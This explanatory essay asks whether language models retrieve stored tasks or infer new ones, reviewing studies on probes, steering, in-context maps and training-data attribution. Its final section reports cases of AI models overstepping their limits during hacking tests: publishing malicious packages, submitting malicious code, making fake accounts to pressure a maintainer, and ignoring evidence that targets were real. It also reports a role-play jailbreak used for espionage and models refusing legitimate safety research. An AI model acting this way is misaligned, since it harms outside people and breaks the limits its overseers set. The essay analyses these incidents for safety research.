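Those prompts can still be too similar to the training prompts. If all the "recall" prompts ask for antonyms and all the "inference" prompts use one invented rule, a probe could score 100% on new prompts just by recognising antonyms. A useful control is to give each task a random label and use it for all of that task's prompts. If a probe can predict these labels on new prompts, it has learned to recognise individual tasks. Hewitt and Liang proposed this kind of control in 2019, using random labels for words. Shuffling the labels prompt by prompt is a weaker check, because accuracy on new prompts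 will then be near chance unless test prompts have leaked into training.

The hardest test uses kinds of task that were not in the probe's training data, such as capital cities and a second invented rule. A probe should pass only if it detects something that known tasks have in common.

### One direction for reasoning and memory

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction in a model's activations separates questions that need reasoning from those that need memory. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Their reasoning questions included GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems, and MGSM, its translation into ten languages. Their memory questions included PopQA, which asks for facts, and the humanities part of C-Eval, which contains Chinese exam questions.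 They also split MMLU-Pro, which contains college-level multiple-choice questions, by having GPT-4o score each question from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning).

The direction at a given layer is the difference between two averages:

r = (average h on reasoning questions) − (average h on memory questions)

Questions with higher GPT-4o scores also tended to lie further along r, with a rank correlation of 0.84 in Llama 3 and 0.75 in Mistral. Programming problems, which need both memory and reasoning, fell near the boundary.

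To find out whether the direction affects behaviour, Hong and colleagues added a multiple of r to the model's state, h′ = h + αr. They used a positive α for reasoning questions and a negative α for memory questions, and tuned its size on separate data. These are the accuracies in per cent, before and after steering:

| Questions | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | Mistral | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, memory part | 41.1 → 48.3 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 19.4 → 25.0 |
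| PopQA | 33.4 → 35.6 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 19.2 → 20.1 |
| C-Eval, humanities | 45.2 → 47.4 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 38.2 → 44.0 | 26.0 → 28.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning part | 24.2 → 33.5 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 11.3 → 16.5 |
| GSM8K | 49.0 → 53.1 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 11.5 → 12.3 |
| MGSM | 28.5 → 34.6 | 45.8 → 47.0 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 10.1 → 11.3 |

The large gains were mostly on MMLU-Pro. Elsewhere, steering usually added less than three points. The models also had only 200 tokens for each answer, so steering may have helped partly by making them reach an answer sooner.

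To interpret such gains, we need to know how much steering by the same amount in a random direction would help. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) made this comparison when they steered Qwen3-14B between its states for three kinds of reasoning. On at most 15 questions that the model had got wrong, steering corrected 40% and random directions corrected 32%, a difference that could easily be chance. Hong and colleagues steered Llama 3 on 184 questions that it had answered wrongly and that lay on the unexpected side of the boundary. Steering corrected 21% of these, but each question had ten options, so switching to another answer at random would have corrected about 11%.

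Hong and colleagues' best evidence comes from GSM-Symbolic, which rewrites 100 GSM8K problems with new numbers and other details. Steering the models away from reasoning lowered accuracy more on the rewritten problems than on the originals, and weak steering slightly raised accuracy on the originals. They suggest that the models had memorised some of the original problems. Differences in subject or format can't explain the result, because both sets share them. If the rewritten problems are harder, though, any disturbance to the models might lower accuracy more on those problems.

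### Does the direction survive further training?

A developer using this direction as a monitor would prefer to find it once and keep using it. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, August 2026) tested whether that works on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion weights. The test set had 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. A single direction, found by the same difference of averages, classified 99.75% of held-out questions correctly. A probe that could use all 1,024 numbers in the state did no better.

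Nabi then examined a public version of the model further trained on GSM8K with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces the better ones. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions averaged only 0.45 across layers and fell as low as 0.17. Yet a new probe still classified 99.5% of questions correctly, so the distinction was as easy to read as before, but in a different direction.

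Nabi tested each direction only on the model it came from, so the change in direction doesn't show that a fixed monitor would fail. A direction with a cosine of 0.45 to the new one still captures 45% of the distance between the two groups' averages, which might be enough to separate them. More than one direction can also work. In one middle layer of the original model, the difference of averages and the probe's weights had a cosine of about 0.73, and both separated the groups almost perfectly. The results come from one tiny model and one trained version of it, but they are a good reason to recheck a probe after any further training.

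### Mathematics or reasoning?

Nabi also trained a classifier on the words of the questions, with no access to the language model, and it was right 96.0% of the time. If "reasoning" questions are mathematics and "memory" questions are trivia, a probe may only be detecting the subject matter. In an earlier version of Nabi's data, without matched lengths, question length alone gave about 96.5% accuracy.

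Hong and colleagues argue that their direction isn't superficial because it works across subjects, languages and question formats. However, their labels have the same confound. They instructed GPT-4o to add 0.5 to a question's score if it contains numbers and 0.3 for each step of calculation, and they count any question above 0.5 as reasoning. The bottom of the scale covers both factual recall and "the inference of humanities knowledge". One example in the instructions, a legal question that requires several steps of reasoning, scores only 0.35 because it belongs to the humanities. The correlation of 0.84 may therefore partly reflect how well the direction detects numbers and calculations.

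Other reasoning probes have similar problems. In a study by Sahoo and colleagues, a probe distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive questions with 100% accuracy, but each kind came from a different dataset. After the researchers subtracted everything that could be predicted from the dataset, the number of options and the response length, accuracy fell to 33.5%, which is chance. Because each dataset contained only one kind of reasoning, subtracting the dataset also subtracts the label, and the researchers acknowledge that this may remove real signal. The experiment shows that the probe's success had another possible explanation, but it can't show that the model represents all three kinds of reasoning in the same way.

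*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traced which internal features of the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 contribute to a probe's score. The reasoning probe was meant to distinguish questions that join several facts (reasoning) from questions about a single fact (memory). One feature contributed to the score on 71 reasoning prompts and no memory prompts. It responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", so it probably detects how the questions are phrased.

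Even a probe without these confounds would not separate retrieval from inference as defined here. Working out (5 + 2) × 3 uses stored arithmetic, and naming the capital of the USA uses a stored task for capitals. If K contains both tasks, both questions involve retrieval. Hong and colleagues' direction might distinguish calculating an answer from looking it up, but their questions contain no new tasks.

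### A test with known training tasks

A fairer test would use small transformers whose training tasks are all known, such as those trained on Markov chains. It could work like this:

1. Draw 1,000 chains and split them at random into sets A and B. Train one transformer on sequences from A mixed with sequences from fresh chains that never repeat. Train a second one in the same way with B. The mixture rewards a model for storing the repeated chains and for having a general method for the rest.
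2. Prompt both models with chains from A and B. Keep the prompts on which the first model follows the memorising predictor for A and the generalising predictor for B, while the second does the reverse.
3. Train a separate probe for each model to tell retrieval from inference, and test it on chains that the probe's training left out.
4. Remove the probe's direction from the model's state, and check whether answers on stored chains move towards those of the generalising predictor.

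The same prompt would then count as retrieval in one model and inference in the other, so the prompt's content could not explain why probes succeed in both models. A classifier that sees only the prompts should perform no better than chance, and if it does better, step 2 has selected unusual chains. Testing the probe on a different family of tasks, such as linear functions, would show whether it detects a general signal.

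A researcher could adapt this to a large model by further training two copies on different halves of a set of invented tasks. The result might not carry over to tasks from pretraining, because the model could store those tasks differently.

### Readable but unused

Step 4 is necessary because a probe can read information that the model doesn't use. For example, Li, Campbell and colleagues' probe identified tasks from states that could not trigger those tasks.

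Palit and colleagues tested the difference by removing features. For a probe that detects toxic text, removing the features that fed only the probe cut its average score from about 103 to 41 but never changed the model's next token. Removing the features that fed only the output changed the next token on 92% of reasoning prompts and on all prompts for the other concepts, while the probe scores hardly changed. They checked only the most likely next token, so the probe's features could still influence later words.

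### Maps of invented grids

A probe might still detect inference if it found a structure that exists only in the prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, looked for such structures in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid, then took a random walk over the grid and gave the model the words in the order of the walk. The prompt did not include the grid, but a correct next word had to be a neighbour of the last word on it.

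The researchers averaged the model's states for each word and plotted them in two dimensions. After enough of the walk, the points formed the grid. To measure this, they used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the states of neighbouring words:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over neighbours i and j

For example, suppose apple, car and bird lie in a row, and their states are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2. The energy is 1 + 1 = 2. If the states were 0, 2 and 1, it would be 4 + 1 = 5. In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at naming neighbours.

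When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a new ring, the model learned to follow it, but the two main dimensions of the activations still showed the usual order. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth dimensions.

Park and colleagues asked whether the model was only copying neighbours from earlier in the walk. With n words, the chance that a given word has already appeared after l steps is roughly 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l, or 87% for 25 words and 50 steps. Unlike this curve, the model's accuracy rose slowly at first and then quickly. This rules out perfect copying, but perhaps not less reliable copying.

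The grid in the activations could also come from an attention head that adds some of the previous word's state to the current word's. This would make the states of words that often follow each other more similar, so their averages could form a grid even if the model doesn't represent relations such as "two squares down".

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes a harder version, in which each place on a hidden grid produces one of four words at random. Some pairs of words from neighbouring places never appeared together in the walk. The model predicted these pairs anyway, so it was using more than the pairs it had seen. But the task was still to continue the walk.

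### Can the models use the map?

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use such a map for something else. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights and an OLMo 2 model with 13 billion. They call a representation inert if researchers can decode it but it has no causal effect on the model's response.

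The models struggled even to continue the walk when it was in the user's message and they had to answer after a few formatting tokens, though they reliably named a valid neighbour when the walk was part of their own reply. The map in their activations was about equally clear in both cases.

In the main test, the model saw the walk and then examples of a rule, such as "city → wing", where "wing" lies two squares below "city". It had to apply the rule to a new word. On four-by-four grids, the open models were right about 40% of the time for rules of one or two steps. Guessing one of the neighbours seen in the walk would be right 33% of the time on the one-step rule.

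The two-step result is also close to what a model could get without a map. A four-by-four grid has only eight pairs of words that are two steps apart vertically, and the prompt showed six of them. Those pairs and the new word use up 13 of the 16 words, so guessing among the remaining three would also give 33%.

When the prompt stated each word's position, some models scored above 75% on the same rules. They could therefore learn the rule from examples, and their main difficulty was forming or using the map. The map was less clear in the states of the example words than in those of the walk, so part of it was missing where the models needed it, and longer walks did not help.

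Lepori and colleagues also tested four reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some did much better than the open models when the words lay on a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models were almost perfect when the prompt described the grid. Without a description, they could often say that the walk came from a four-by-four or five-by-five grid, but the scoring accepted any mention of the right grid, even if the words were in the wrong places. All these models date from 2025, and the result may not hold for current ones, given how quickly scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose in 2026.

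### A hidden reversal

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) combines decoding with a behavioural test of inference. The model sees one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "teq", and chooses "left" or "right". It then sees the correct answer and a reward. Occasionally, without warning, the correct side switches for all four words.

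Suppose the answer was left for "baf" and right for "teq". After a switch, the model answers "left" for "baf" and learns that this is now wrong. If it relearns each word separately, it will still answer "right" for "teq". If it infers that everything has switched, it will answer "left", although it has not yet seen "teq" under the new rule. Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if, across all its switches, the model was right on this first new word significantly more often than chance.

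Eleven open models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights showed inference in 16.2% of valid sessions, and larger models showed it more often. People showed it more often than the models, but the comparison favours people because the researchers had excluded 17 of the 58 participants for scoring below 80% overall.

Zeng and Wang then trained decoders to identify the current rule. They trained each decoder on one pair of words and tested it on another, so it could not succeed by recognising the words. The decoders were 85.0% accurate in sessions with inference and 75.4% accurate in sessions without. This difference suggests that the models represented the rule more consistently across words when they inferred the switch. In sessions without inference, a decoder could still usually identify the rule even when the model failed to apply it to new words, which is another case of a model making poor use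 of information that a decoder can read.

Two further experiments trained the models. In the first, training on similar sessions with other nonsense words raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2% to 76.1% and made the rule's representation more consistent. In the second, the training rewarded only consistent directions in the activations, not correct answers, and the share still rose to 43.2%. Training the upper layers produced the largest improvement. The second result is better evidence than decoding alone that the representation matters. But the training used the true rule for every trial, so it may also have taught the models to track the rule. Repeating the second experiment with shuffled rule labels would show how much the consistent directions themselves contribute.

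"Inference" also has a narrower meaning here than in the definition based on K. After the first few switches, the prompt has shown both sets of answers, so the model only has to choose between them. The models trained on similar sessions had also practised the reversal, so it belongs to K. These models had more consistent representations, so a probe that used consistency as a sign of a new task would misclassify the reversal as new.

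## Can the training data show where an answer came from?

Whether a model retrieved a task depends on K, the tasks it acquired in training. Neither behaviour nor activations reveal K directly, but the training text might. Researchers can search it for passages that match an output, or estimate how the output would change if they removed a document or gave it more weight in training.

### Searching for matching text

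The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for searching it. The tool covers 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. Its index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so all occurrences of a phrase sit next to each other, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary. This lets the tool find long matches without reading the whole corpus. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds.

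In one example, OLMo solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. One line of its solution, which calculates the number of ways to choose four things from ten (210), appears word for word in the training data. The model may have recalled this line, but it would probably have written the same thing if it had worked it out. The match also doesn't show where the rest of the solution came from. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the output.

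A missing match is harder to interpret, because exact search fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks the match, and on passages of more than 15 tokens OLMoTrace was far worse than another tool at ranking the true source highly. The search tool in *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) allows for words that have been added, dropped or replaced by similar ones. It searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds, and it found test questions in training text that exact search had missed.

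*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that problems from MATH-500, a mathematics test, had entered the training data in Chinese translation. Some also had a different quantity as the answer, such as the sum of the numerator and denominator of the original answer. Training on these versions still taught the model the answer, even though they shared almost no word sequences with the test.

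Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for training items that would teach a model to solve a test problem, regardless of wording. They compared numerical representations of the texts, then had a language model judge the closest pairs. They searched all of OLMo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data, and found such items for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these items.

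They then trained OLMo 3 further on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. The model could not have recalled answers to the half it wasn't trained on, so it must have learned something about that type of problem. Searching the training data for those questions would find no match, even though the model would be retrieving a task it had practised. Accuracy on a related test did not rise, but OLMo 3 scored near chance on that test anyway, so this is weak evidence of how far the learning extends.

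### Estimating influence

A search shows which text was available to the model, not which text made a difference. To measure the difference directly, researchers would have to remove a document, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Doing this for every document is impossible at scale, so they estimate the effect:

influence of a document on an answer ≈ aᵀH⁻¹b

Here, a is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights would raise the answer's probability fastest, and b is the corresponding direction for the document's text. If the two directions are similar, learning the document also made the answer more likely. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the error on the whole training set rises as the weights move. Its inverse shrinks changes that would sharply raise that error.

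Suppose a model has two weights, with a = (2, 1) and b = (3, −2). Without H, the influence is 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 4, so the document seems to help. But suppose the other data resists changes to the first weight ten times as strongly as changes to the second, so that H has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then H⁻¹b is (0.3, −2), and the influence is 0.6 − 2 = −1.4, which means the document made the answer less likely.

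For a model with 7 billion weights, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the error, which is rarely true of neural networks.

### Answers and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two of the company Cohere's Command R models. They sampled 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens) from the pretraining data and ranked them by influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions asked for two-step sums, slopes of lines or solutions to linear equations. The researchers then checked whether the 500 most influential documents for each question contained the answer:

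| Model | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

For slope questions, the influential documents often contained the method instead. Formulas or code for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that computes (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1). Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, while the answers to most factual questions depended on different documents. Control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning mostly lacked this pattern.

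Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' strategy for reasoning is "unlike retrieval", by which they mean retrieval of answers. A model that knows the slope formula can calculate the slope between (1, 2) and (4, 11) as (11 − 2) / (4 − 1) = 3 without having seen those points. But if it learned the formula in training, K contains "find the slope", and the model retrieved that task. The study is therefore evidence that the models didn't recall the answers, but not that they inferred a task.

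The evidence against answer recall also has gaps. The sample was a small part of the pretraining data, and Ruis and colleagues concede that it may have missed rare but highly influential documents. They searched part of the sample for answers that had not ranked highly. For the 20 arithmetic questions, they found individual steps for 13 but a complete answer for only one. They found only three steps for the slopes and equations. So for most questions, they knew of no complete answer that could have ranked highly.

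They also calculated influence only through the feed-forward parts of the models and treated attention as fixed. This matters less for their questions, which came without demonstrations. But in-context learning depends on attention, so the same calculation could miss much of what training contributed to it.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

Later researchers extended this work to other stages of training. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence estimation to fine-tuning, which Ruis and colleagues had left out. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that starting with abstract procedures improved a model's later training on language, code and mathematics, which suggests that models can learn procedures separately from their usual content.

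In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence estimates are right. They trained small models with and without the sentences that supported a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, then examined the facts that only the models trained with those sentences had learned. Among the ten Wikipedia sentences ranked most influential for each fact, only 19% mentioned both halves of it, while 66% mentioned just one, such as Paris without France. Mentions of one half may have helped the model guess. But a document that states the answer can matter without ranking near the top, which makes the Cohere study's low figures for reasoning questions less convincing. The contrast with factual questions in that study is harder to dismiss, because the same method produced both sets of figures.

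Influence estimates can also find useful text that a search would miss. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) examined 15 grammatical phenomena. Removing the most influential sentences that did not contain the phenomenon itself lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested small models on a combination of operations that was certainly absent from training. They trained the models on web text and artificial arithmetic, which included multiplying then adding but never adding then multiplying. A test problem might start with 7, add 45 and multiply by 3, giving 156. The larger model, with 152 million weights, solved all 200 such problems. If K contains the single operations and allows a model to join them in any order, this is recombination.

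The researchers then went back to a point when the model solved only 17 problems, and continued training without one kind of data:

| Data removed | Problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random passages | 148 |
| Calculations described in words | 144 |
| Calculations written as code | 139 |
| Separate facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176 | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

The worked examples had the same format as the test, so without them the model may have lacked the format rather than the method. Code did help at an earlier stage. After 800 steps of arithmetic training, a smaller model first trained on code solved 130 problems, while one first trained on web text solved 26.

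Influence estimates for a whole training run correlated only weakly with the effects of retraining (about 0.2), while estimates for 100 steps at a time correlated at 0.86 to 0.99. The ranking of individual passages barely carried over to another run with a different random seed (a correlation of at most 0.09), but the patterns for whole kinds of data did. There may therefore be no stable answer to which document a model learned something from, even when researchers can identify the kind of text.

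### Tracing a solution token by token

A written solution may contain memorised fragments even if its method is sound. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives each token three scores, for the influence of the words just before it (local), the earlier part of the solution (mid-range) and the question (long-range).

The local score is the rank correlation between the model's probabilities for its 20 most likely next tokens and how often each of those tokens follows the preceding words in the training corpus. The other two scores use counts of how often each token appears together with important words in the solution or the question. In one example, OLMo 2 had to count how often a fruit appeared in a list and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The token "5" had a local score of 0.81 and a long-range score of 0.03, so the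 model may have continued a common phrase instead of counting.

Li and colleagues tested the method on wrong steps in arithmetic, counting and capitalisation problems. The highest-scoring token was wrong 31.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a random choice. The three highest-scoring tokens included 50.5% of the wrong tokens, compared with 29.5% for a random choice of three. The local score was the highest of the three scores for up to 67% of wrong tokens, depending on the task.

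The method does better than chance, but its first choice is usually a correct token, and another model must first find the wrong step. A high score also doesn't prove memorisation, because a model that calculates 2 + 2 will write 4, the same token that follows "2 + 2 =" in most text. Correct steps scored higher than wrong ones on ordinary problems but lower on problems with unusual numbers or formats, as one would expect if the model used familiar phrases even when they didn't fit.

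### Comparing seen and unseen questions

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, published in October, sorted whole sets of questions by whether their content was in OLMo 2's training data. The unseen facts came from news after the model's release. These are the accuracies for the version with 32 billion weights:

| Questions | Seen in training | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Facts (multiple choice) | 80–83% | 42–61% |
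| School mathematics | 72–90% | 82–88% |

The paper's main analysis gives about 44% for both sets of unseen facts, but it leaves out every question that any of the models answered correctly in an open-ended version. The results in the table include those questions.

Whether the model had seen the content in training mattered much more for facts than for mathematics, as the Cohere study also suggested. But the unseen mathematics problems closely resembled problems in the training data, so the model could have solved them by retrieving a practised task. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their string matching can miss paraphrases.

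One study tried to trace knowledge from the training data through a model's internal states to its answers. On facts about things named only once in the corpus, the smallest model was right 54% of the time, while a linear probe gave correct answers an average score of 84%. The researchers conclude that the model stored facts it failed to express. However, a probe that scored wrong answers just as highly would produce the same average.

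The largest model also correctly judged whether its own answers were right 84% of the time on seen academic facts, but only about 54% of the time on the filtered unseen ones. Since 83% of its answers to the academic questions were right, approving every answer would have been almost as accurate. This is weak evidence that a model can detect when a question is unfamiliar.

### When the method is in the training data

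Suppose a search of the training data finds a page that explains how to calculate a slope, and a model calculates slopes correctly after seeing three solved examples. The model may have retrieved the method from training, or it may have worked the method out from the examples, in which case the page played no part. An influence estimate would help only if it covered the weights that the model uses to process the examples.

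Retraining without any pages about slopes would be a better test. If the new model failed on the same prompt, the original had probably relied on a stored method. If the new model succeeded, it might still have recombined subtraction and division. Such tests take a lot of computation. The retraining in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* took about 5,700 hours of processor time, even though it used far less training text than a large model needs.

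Outsiders can't trace an answer to the training data of most leading models, because the developers keep that data private. Li and colleagues knew of only two model families with fully open and searchable data, OLMo and Pythia, and Pythia was too weak for their problems. Hidden test sets don't make up for this lack of access. People who dispute whether an AI-generated proof was already published can search the literature, but not the model's training data.

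Developers could run these searches themselves, since OLMoTrace works for any model whose training data the operator can access. They could report how many close matches they found for each test problem without releasing the training text. Outsiders would then have to trust the search, including the developer's choice of what counts as a close match.

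## Does the distinction help to predict behaviour on new high-stakes requests?

Developers can train and test a model on only a finite number of situations, and users will keep bringing it new ones. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledged that it had tried only some scenarios, so it could not conclude from good results that models would never undermine safety research in real use.

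The distinction between retrieval and inference might help with this problem. A model that retrieves matches a new request to a familiar kind and acts by the habits it learned for that kind. Test results for the kind then carry over to the new request, provided that the match is right. Let m be the share of new requests that the model matches correctly, a how often it does harm after a correct match, and b how often it does harm after a wrong one. Then

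harm rate = m·a + (1 − m)·b

Suppose a test finds that the model does harm in 0.1% of the requests it matches correctly (a). If it mismatches 5% of new requests (m) and does harm in 40% of those (b), the overall rate of harm is 2.1%, about twenty times the tested rate. A test of clear examples estimates a but gives almost no information about m or b.

### Wrong matches in both directions

A harmful request can look harmless. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that attackers were using its model Claude for espionage. Smith (2025) reports that the company called this the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. According to The Blaze's *'Unprecedented'*, the attackers first misled Claude through extended role-play. Anthropic reported that they had presented the work as defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Testing a network's defences involves many of the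 same steps as attacking it, so the purpose is often the only difference. If Claude classified the request as defensive testing, its training against helping attackers may have been sound but had no effect here.

A harmless request can also look like a harmful one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to help with legitimate safety research. Research on how models misbehave has to describe misbehaviour, and that description alone may have led the models to treat these requests like ones they had learned to refuse.

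Neither case proves that a model retrieved anything. A model that worked out the attackers' request from scratch would have started from the same false description, and the refusals may have had other causes.

### Why retrieval might be safer

Retrieval may also be preferable because a tester who knows which kind of task a model has retrieved can check how it handles that kind, even when the model has chosen the wrong one. For example, a model that ignores the words "base 9" will answer 89 to 27 + 62 every time, and a tester can plan for that. If the model has only just inferred the task, the tester has no past behaviour on it to check.

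The model may also infer the wrong aim. Suppose a hospital gives a model three examples of shift swaps that a manager approved, all of which left a senior nurse on the ward. The model could infer "approve every swap" or "approve swaps that leave a senior nurse on the ward", because both rules fit the examples. The rules give different answers only when a swap would leave no senior nurse. A model that retrieved an ordinary staffing rule would probably reject that swap, correctly.

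I would not conclude from this that either process is safer in general, but they call for different tests.

Testers need borderline requests that the model could match to either of two kinds if it retrieves a known task, but if it infers a new one, they need requests for which the different aims that fit the examples call for different responses.

### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In 2026, several models attacked real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. In September, Anthropic assessed four such incidents, all from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed.

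AISI had found another incident in July. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, so its results don't represent ordinary use. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

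At first sight, these look like wrong matches. Mythos 5's written reasoning kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to assume they are in one when unsure. Its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but the model's reasoning during the incident clearly reached that judgment only about 1% of the time. The context had evidently led the model to interpret real evidence as part of an exercise, much as other models mistook new games for Tetris.

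Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it had reached a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. The company had almost the same name as the exercise's fictional target.

### Facts about the target and permission to attack

If a wrong match caused the attacks, correcting it should stop them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying AISI's incident in a simulation. The researchers took a summary of the model's work up to just before the attack and added up to 16 details suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. With more than about four details, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 details.

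Anthropic ran similar replays of its own incidents. The table combines its results for Opus 4.7 with AISI's for Mythos 5:

| Model | What the researchers added | Runs in which the model went on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice from the site prohibiting access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A forceful prohibition in the user's message | 0% |
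| Mythos 5 | 16 details about the maintainer and the test | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | The same details and a section saying not to attack | 12% |

After the site's notice, Opus 4.7 mostly just read pages. A prohibition greatly changed both models' behaviour, while evidence that the target was real had little or no effect.

This counts against the idea that Mythos 5 attacked because it mistook a real person for a simulated one. But the model may still have wrongly matched the whole job to "hacking exercise" and acted as it would in one, regardless of what it later learned about the target. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they would need details of the training to check this. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm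 real people. A model's correct answer about a situation is therefore a poor guide to how it will act there, just as a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use.

Anthropic's replay of its own Mythos 5 incident had a partly different result. When the model was about to commit to its plan, signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still continued the attack about 45% of the time. But one line explicitly stating that the machine was live on the public internet stopped the model from attacking by its original route in every run, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

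A plain statement may have worked in one replay and not in the other because of where the information appeared. Anthropic put its line in the latest output, whereas AISI put its details in a long summary. In another of Anthropic's replays, a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when the reminder came last, but in only 40% when three more of the model's own steps followed it. AISI also let the model continue for up to 50 steps, which gave it more chances to return to the attack.

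This momentum is hard to explain if the model keeps choosing whichever familiar kind of task best fits the evidence. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to the plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never acknowledged this, even though it had seen many more signs that the system was real.

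### Impossible tasks and wrong aims

Pressure to finish an impossible task may explain more than a wrong match does. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes a separate intrusion, into the AI company Hugging Face, to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. AISI's exercises had no apparent solution, and Cyber Daily reports that AISI believes this pushed the models towards more transgressive strategies.

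One of Anthropic's incidents supports this explanation. An internal research model attacked outside systems after its assigned target had shut down. When the researchers replayed the incident and gave the model a permitted way to stop, it stopped every time within four steps of finding the target gone. Having that option doesn't correct a wrong match, so the attack must have depended at least partly on not having it.

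The incidents are also consistent with the concern that a model may infer the wrong aim. Anthropic's prompts never stated which systems were in scope, so the models had to work out the limits. When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 what the real company's site was, it gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise, and 25% to an unrelated real company. It had worked out the limits badly, but a one-in-four chance of attacking an unrelated company should have been enough to stop it, however it arrived at that figure. A tester who knew whether the model had retrieved or inferred its task would still not have known that it would take such a risk.

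The testers had expected safety training to cover more than it did. AISI had not told the models to avoid deceiving people because "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training, according to a statement quoted by Cyber Daily. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a hacking exercise that showed mixed signs of being simulated or real and could not be solved within its limits.

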